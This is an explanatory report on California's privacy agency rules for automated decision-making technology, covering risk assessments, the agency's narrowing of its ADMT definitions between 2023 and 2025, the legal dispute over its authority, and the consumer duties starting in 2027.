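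Businesses have until December 31, 2027 to assess activities they began before 2026. The first filing, for assessments conducted in 2026 and 2027, is due on April 1, 2028, and later filings are due each April 1. A business must review its assessments at least every three years and update them within 45 days of a material change. It must keep each assessment until the processing ends or until five years after completing the assessment, whichever is later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

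### An example: scoring job applicants

Suppose a retailer plans to use a program that scores each job applicant's résumé and rejects low scorers without human review. The retailer would be using ADMT to make a significant decision, so it must complete a risk assessment first. If a recruiter instead reviewed every score together with other relevant information, and had the authority to change the result, the program would not count as ADMT. The retailer might then not need an assessment, unless the program used sensitive information or something like recorded interviews.

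The employment law firm Littler explains that employees who take part in the processing must also take part in the assessment, so the retailer can't leave it entirely to its lawyers. At ten minutes per résumé, the program saves about 133 hours of reading, and applicants get a faster answer. A test on past applications then shows that the program marks people down for gaps in employment, which hurts women returning from maternity leave. The possible harms are unlawful discrimination and lost wages, and the applicants would be unlikely to discover the cause.

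The retailer removes employment gaps from the scoring and has a recruiter read the 120 applications nearest the cutoff. These changes lower the risk of discrimination, but the reading takes 20 hours, which reduces the time saved to 113 hours. The regulations give no formula for comparing hours of reading with a lost job. Someone with authority to take part in the decision has to make that judgment and approve the assessment.

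In its April filing, the retailer adds one to its count of ADMT assessments. If the agency asks for the report, it will learn about the scoring program, the safeguards and the decision to go ahead. The report can leave out the hours saved and the test result, although a safeguard about employment gaps would strongly suggest what the test found. If the retailer had used the program despite concluding that the risks outweighed the benefits, it would not have broken the assessment rules, but it might well have broken employment discrimination law.

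### The amendments of November 2026

Less than a year after these regulations took effect, the board had a draft that would amend three of the sections: 7122 on the independence of audits, 7124 on certifying audits and 7157 on submitting information about risk assessments. The draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations (Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS))* (2026), is named after a different subject, the browser signals that tell websites not to sell or share a person's data.

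The California Privacy Protection Agency's *November 5* (2026) meeting page includes a draft notice of proposed rulemaking and a draft initial statement of reasons, the documents a California agency uses to open formal rulemaking. The amendments had therefore not reached that stage when the board met. The public has at least 45 days to comment once the agency publishes the notice, so the 2025 versions of all three sections still apply in early December 2026. Because the first filings are not due until April 2028, the agency has time to change the requirements before any business has to meet them.

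## The dispute over the agency's authority to regulate automated decisions

Proposition 24 required the agency to adopt regulations by July 1, 2022. The agency published its first draft on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) in November 2023 and adopted a final text in July 2025, three years late. In between, it narrowed its definition of ADMT twice. Business groups, state legislators and Mactaggart himself argued that the drafts went beyond what voters had authorized. The agency has never agreed, and says it narrowed the rules to make them simpler to follow.

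### Three definitions

Under CPPA's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023), a program counted as ADMT if it made a decision or merely helped to "facilitate human decisionmaking." A program that ranks 800 résumés for a recruiter would have qualified, however little the recruiter relied on it. Applicants could have refused the ranking unless the employer had no reasonable alternative, and the draft presumed that an alternative existed if anyone in the industry had used one. Recruiters have long read résumés by hand, so most employers would have struggled to rebut that presumption. The draft's example of an employer that could rebut it was a service screening thousands of résumés within a few hours for a same-day job.

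The draft included an option for the board to let consumers opt out of profiling for "behavioral advertising", with none of the usual exceptions. Its definitions did not include the term, so it was unclear whether a shop's use of its own sales records would count.

In March 2024 the board voted 3-2 to move a revised version toward formal rulemaking, as IAPP's *After contentious meeting CPPA moves AI rules forward* reported. Mactaggart and Lydia de la Torre, who was about to leave the board, voted against. De la Torre warned that an agency exceeding its delegation would face extensive litigation and could lose "not only the rules but potentially the delegation", according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Mactaggart thought the board was "getting far afield from privacy."

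In its November 2024 proposal, the California Privacy Protection Agency changed "facilitate" to "substantially facilitate", which meant using a program's output as "a key factor" in a person's decision. The résumé ranking would probably have met this test if a recruiter started at the top of the list, because the ranking would then determine whose résumés she read. If she read all 800 résumés and then glanced at the ranking, it might not have. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF 2025) told the agency that it was unclear how much reliance made an output a key factor. At the low end, FPF wrote, a program may only tabulate data into one of the many metrics that a qualified person weighs.

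The same proposal defined behavioral advertising to include ads based on what people do on a company's own websites and apps, so businesses would have had to offer an opt-out from those ads.

The final regulations cover only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations also exclude advertising to a consumer from the definition of a significant decision.

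| Text | What counted as ADMT | The résumé ranking | Ads from a company's own customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 draft | Technology that makes a decision or facilitates a person's decision | ADMT, even if the recruiter barely relies on it | An opt-out, as an option for the board to discuss |
| November 2024 proposal | Technology that replaces a person's decision, or whose output is a key factor in it | ADMT if the ranking is a key factor | Consumers could opt out |
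| 2025 regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a person's decision | Probably ADMT for applicants whom nobody reviews | No opt-out under the ADMT rules |

A recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 800 résumés ranked by a program is a difficult case under the final text. She reviews those 20 properly, but she knows only the rank of the other 780 applicants. The California Privacy Protection Agency refused commenters' request to exempt the search-term software that recruiters use to narrow a pool, because the rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) would apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement. By the same reasoning, the ranking program is ADMT for the 780. An employer could answer that the recruiter looked at the ranking and chose where to stop, and that the agency does not expect a reviewer to analyze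 "all" information. The applicants seem to have the better argument, because a recruiter who sees only their rank has no other relevant information to review.

### What the voters authorized

The legal case against the drafts starts from the undisputed premise that regulations may not "vary from or enlarge the statute's terms," in the words of one comment letter that CPPA published. California courts decide for themselves whether a regulation falls within the power that a statute delegates. If it does, they defer to the agency on whether the regulation is reasonably necessary. Businesses therefore had good reason to argue about the agency's authority as well as the wisdom of the rules.

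CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency* calls the clause on automated decision-making technology "a narrow provision" on access and opt-out rights. On this view, the agency could write few rules beyond those for answering access requests and honoring opt-outs.

The agency relies on more than the ADMT clause. Section 1798.185(a) calls for regulations that further the act's purposes, "including, but not limited to" the listed subjects, and two other provisions let the agency adopt additional rules for the same end. The list is therefore not exhaustive, but each rule must still further the act's purposes, and a court might hesitate to let general words override the limits of a specific clause. Consumer Reports (2025) found "clear statutory authority" in the risk clause, which is a sound basis for risk assessments but a much weaker one for an individual's right to opt out.

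The Chamber's premise counts against some rules more than others. Requiring notice before use is easy to defend, because people cannot opt out of a program they don't know about. Section 7201 of the November 2024 proposal, which the agency later deleted, set extra requirements for businesses that identify or profile people by physical characteristics such as face or voice. Those requirements were harder to justify under a clause about access and opt-outs.

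### Advertising to existing customers

At the board's meeting on November 8, 2024, advertisers criticized the opt-out for a company's own customer data. In CPPA's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2024), Lou Mastria of the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, compared it to asking a shopkeeper not to recommend anything to customers. Jeffrey Worthe, a board member and real estate developer, said the opt-out, as critics presented it, seemed "a pretty strange restriction."

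Neelofer Shaikh, an agency attorney, answered that the draft prohibited nothing, and that consumers could tell one business to stop using their information this way, much as they might unsubscribe from an email list. Vinhcent Le, who had helped develop the drafts, said consumers might want this choice because a company with many products could use what it knew about a customer to target them with loans or for-profit colleges.

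Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, addressed the agency's authority, which neither answer does. She argued that the statute requires opt-outs for profiling and defines profiling broadly enough to include a company's dealings with its own customers. She said the draft was already narrower than the statute because it covered only "extensive profiling".

Urban was right about the definition, but the statute's own opt-out for targeted advertising covers only activity across different businesses, and her reading would override that limit. Le seemed to take this objection seriously. He told the board that many commenters had said the opt-out was "not the agreement that was made" and that he was "responsive to that."

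### Tools that assist people

Some commenters argued that even the final definition goes too far and that the agency may regulate only fully automated systems. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that its delegation "is not limited to 'solely' automated decisionmaking." This is a strong reading of the text, since the sponsors left out the word "solely" when they borrowed from European law.

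The opposing argument rests on the ordinary meaning of "automated." Project DISCO, a publication of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that an automated decision is one made by technology, not one a person makes with its help. It adds that under the final definition, no one has to judge how much technological help makes a decision automated. That is only partly true, because the agency and businesses must now judge whether human review is sufficient.

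Both readings are plausible. The statute's reference to profiling supports the agency's reading, because an employer can evaluate a worker automatically and still leave the decision to a manager. The agency defended its power to regulate tools used this way but ultimately used little of that power.

### Artificial intelligence

The objection about AI got the most political support. CalChamber wrote that voters did not grant the agency authority over AI anywhere in the statute. Members of the California Legislature made the same complaint in their *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* of February 19, 2025, and pointed out that the Legislature had debated many AI bills the year before. National Law Review's *CA Legislators Charge That Privacy Agency AI Rulemaking Is Beyond Its Authority* quotes their objection to "the Board's incorrect interpretation that CPPA is somehow authorized to regulate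 AI." Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025 that it could carry out Proposition 24 without going beyond its mandate.

The CPRA regulates what businesses do with personal information, whatever software they use, so AI is not outside the agency's authority merely because, as critics correctly noted, the act never mentions it. The Legislature had also added AI to the statute by amendment. As the CPPA noted in its statement of reasons, the amendment, in force since January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

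The objection was stronger against the parts of the proposal covering training AI on personal information, because training a model is not a decision about anyone. Robert Singleton of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the board that training was not a high-risk activity in itself, and that developers would have to identify people in their data to honor opt-outs. The final ADMT rules no longer cover training.

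The legislators' letter is weak evidence of what the law means. The Legislature's debates over AI bills in 2024 could not narrow the authority that voters gave the agency in 2020. The letter mattered more as a political warning, since legislators influence the agency's future powers.

### Mactaggart's dissent

In November 2024, the board voted 4-1 to begin formal rulemaking, with Mactaggart opposed. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions* reports his reasons. He thought the draft regulated technology too broadly, and gave the case of office software: "Using spreadsheets are not automated decisions, but using regression analysis is." He also said that people would be able to opt out of contextual ads, which match the page someone is reading, and that this would "break the Internet." He suggested deleting Articles 10 and 11, which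 contained the risk assessment and ADMT rules.

His examples were weaker than his general point. Under the draft, a company was using ADMT if it ran a spreadsheet regression on its best managers' data and promoted the junior employees who resembled them. This was because the spreadsheet had replaced a human decision. A manager who used a spreadsheet to add up colleagues' evaluation scores was not using ADMT. The draft also excluded ads based only on a person's current interaction with a business, as long as the business didn't build a profile from it or give the information to a third party. That exclusion would have covered most contextual ads.

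He had a stronger case that the draft was too broad. Le, who supported the draft, shared that concern and said he did not want "risk assessments for a Booking.com reservation." Drew Liebert, another member, preferred to use public comment to narrow the draft and reminded the board that "sixty percent of Californians" had voted for the law (the certified figure was 56 percent).

CalChamber cites Mactaggart as having recognized that the proposal far exceeded the agency's authority. Citing him is good advocacy because he sponsored the text, but his view carries very little legal weight. In *Robert L. v. Superior Court* (2003), the California Supreme Court declined to rely on the views of an initiative's drafters because there was no sign that voters had known of them. Voters in 2020 saw the text and the official ballot materials. Mactaggart gave his speech four years later, and he had published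 no explanation of the ADMT clause at the time of the vote. A drafter's account can still help readers find an interpretation they had missed, but the statute's words must support it, as with any other reading.

Deleting all the ADMT rules would also have violated the statute. Urban told the board that the agency was "legally mandated" to write rules on opt-outs, risk assessments and audits, and that it had already been sued for being late. CalChamber filed that suit in 2023. A state appeals court held in February 2024 that the agency could enforce the regulations it had finished, but by then CalChamber had stated on the record that voters had ordered the agency to write the unfinished ones.

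### Costs and the 2025 retreat

The legislators took their cost figures from the agency's own analysis: $3.5 billion in the first year, $1.0 billion a year for the next ten years, and 98,000 initial job losses. The agency expected savings to eventually far exceed the costs. Philip Laird, its general counsel, told the board that the state Department of Finance had generally agreed with the method and asked only for more explanation of some effects on the wider economy.

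Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, instead predicted a "substantial net loss to businesses, consumers and governments." They were consultants writing for CalChamber, so their conclusion is unsurprising, but any forecast of savings a decade away also deserves some suspicion. All these totals cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits, so they do not show the cost of the ADMT rules alone.

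The agency opened formal comments on November 22, 2024 and, after the Los Angeles wildfires, extended the deadline to February 19, 2025. On May 9 it published the narrower text, which took out advertising and AI, removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions, and stopped treating human-assisted decisions as automated. Citizen Portal's *CPPA adopts automated‑decision and cybersecurity audit rules after contentious public comment*, a machine-written summary of the July meeting, puts the staff's revised estimate of direct costs at about $4.8 billion over ten years, down from more than $10 billion.

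The agency received 575 pages of comments from 70 entities in the second comment period, which closed on June 2, Consumer Watchdog reported. It made no further substantive changes. The board adopted the package 5-0 on July 24, 2025, according to Mondaq's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. The board has five seats, so Mactaggart voted for it. California's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations, approved the package on September 23, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the ADMT duties.

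By narrowing the rules, the agency also left a future challenger with less to attack. A court asked to strike down the November 2024 proposal could have started with its provisions on advertising or AI training. A business challenging the final rules would have to argue that the clause creates no new right to opt out at all, or that "automated" excludes a decision in which a person looked at the result without really reviewing it.

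### The duties from January 2027

Suppose a landlord's program scores rental applicants from their own forms and automatically rejects the low scorers. Before using the program, the landlord must give applicants a notice that explains the program's specific purpose, how it works and how the landlord would decide about someone who opts out. The landlord may combine this notice with the privacy notice that businesses already give when they collect information.

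An applicant can then opt out of the program, unless the landlord lets her appeal to a person with the knowledge and authority to overturn the decision. If she can only appeal, she must go through the program first and object afterwards. Either way she can ask for information about the program's logic and the outcome in her case, subject to the exemptions for trade secrets and security.

An employer need not offer job applicants an opt-out if it uses the program only to assess how well they would do the job, and if the program works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers assigning work and setting pay. So even if the résumé ranking counts as automated decision-making technology, the 780 applicants may be entitled to know about it but not to opt out.

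The agency made the final text stricter than the proposal in one respect by removing an exception that would have let businesses deny an opt-out for security, fraud prevention or safety reasons.

### What consumer groups lost

In its June comments, Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the new definition of ADMT left many Californians unprotected. It asked the agency to restore the advertising opt-out and the duty to check whether physical profiling works and whether it discriminates. It also wanted businesses to remind people of their access right after an adverse decision. Losing this reminder may matter more than it seems, because few people study a notice before they apply for an apartment, and they want an explanation when the landlord turns them down.

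The main complaint was about human involvement. According to LAist, supporters of stronger rules said companies could escape the rules by claiming that a tool only advises the people who decide. Other commenters told the agency that employers had already done this to avoid New York City's law on automated hiring tools, and that people tend to defer to a computer's answer even when they are free to reject it.

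The California Privacy Protection Agency answered that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage" and that a reviewer who analyzes an output must spend the time needed to do so. This is a reasonable reading of the definition, and it would catch a reviewer who approves hundreds of rejections in an hour. But applicants will rarely know how long anyone spent on their case, so enforcement depends on the agency's willingness to investigate. The agency has also said that it may revisit the definitions of automated decision-making technology and significant decisions.

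Colorado's new law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, takes effect on the same day as California's ADMT duties. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that the two have "vastly different thresholds", in part because California's rules apply only to businesses and data that the CCPA covers.

The agency has already proposed changes to its ADMT rules. CPPA's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November lists sections 7221 and 7222, which cover the opt-out and access rights, among those the board might amend, along with the rules on browser opt-out signals. CalPrivacy (2026) opened formal rulemaking on that package on December 4. Its announcement describes new duties for opt-out signals, wider reporting requirements and technical revisions for clarity, but mentions no change to who can refuse an automated decision. Comments are due on January 20, 2027, so businesses will begin complying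 under the 2025 text.
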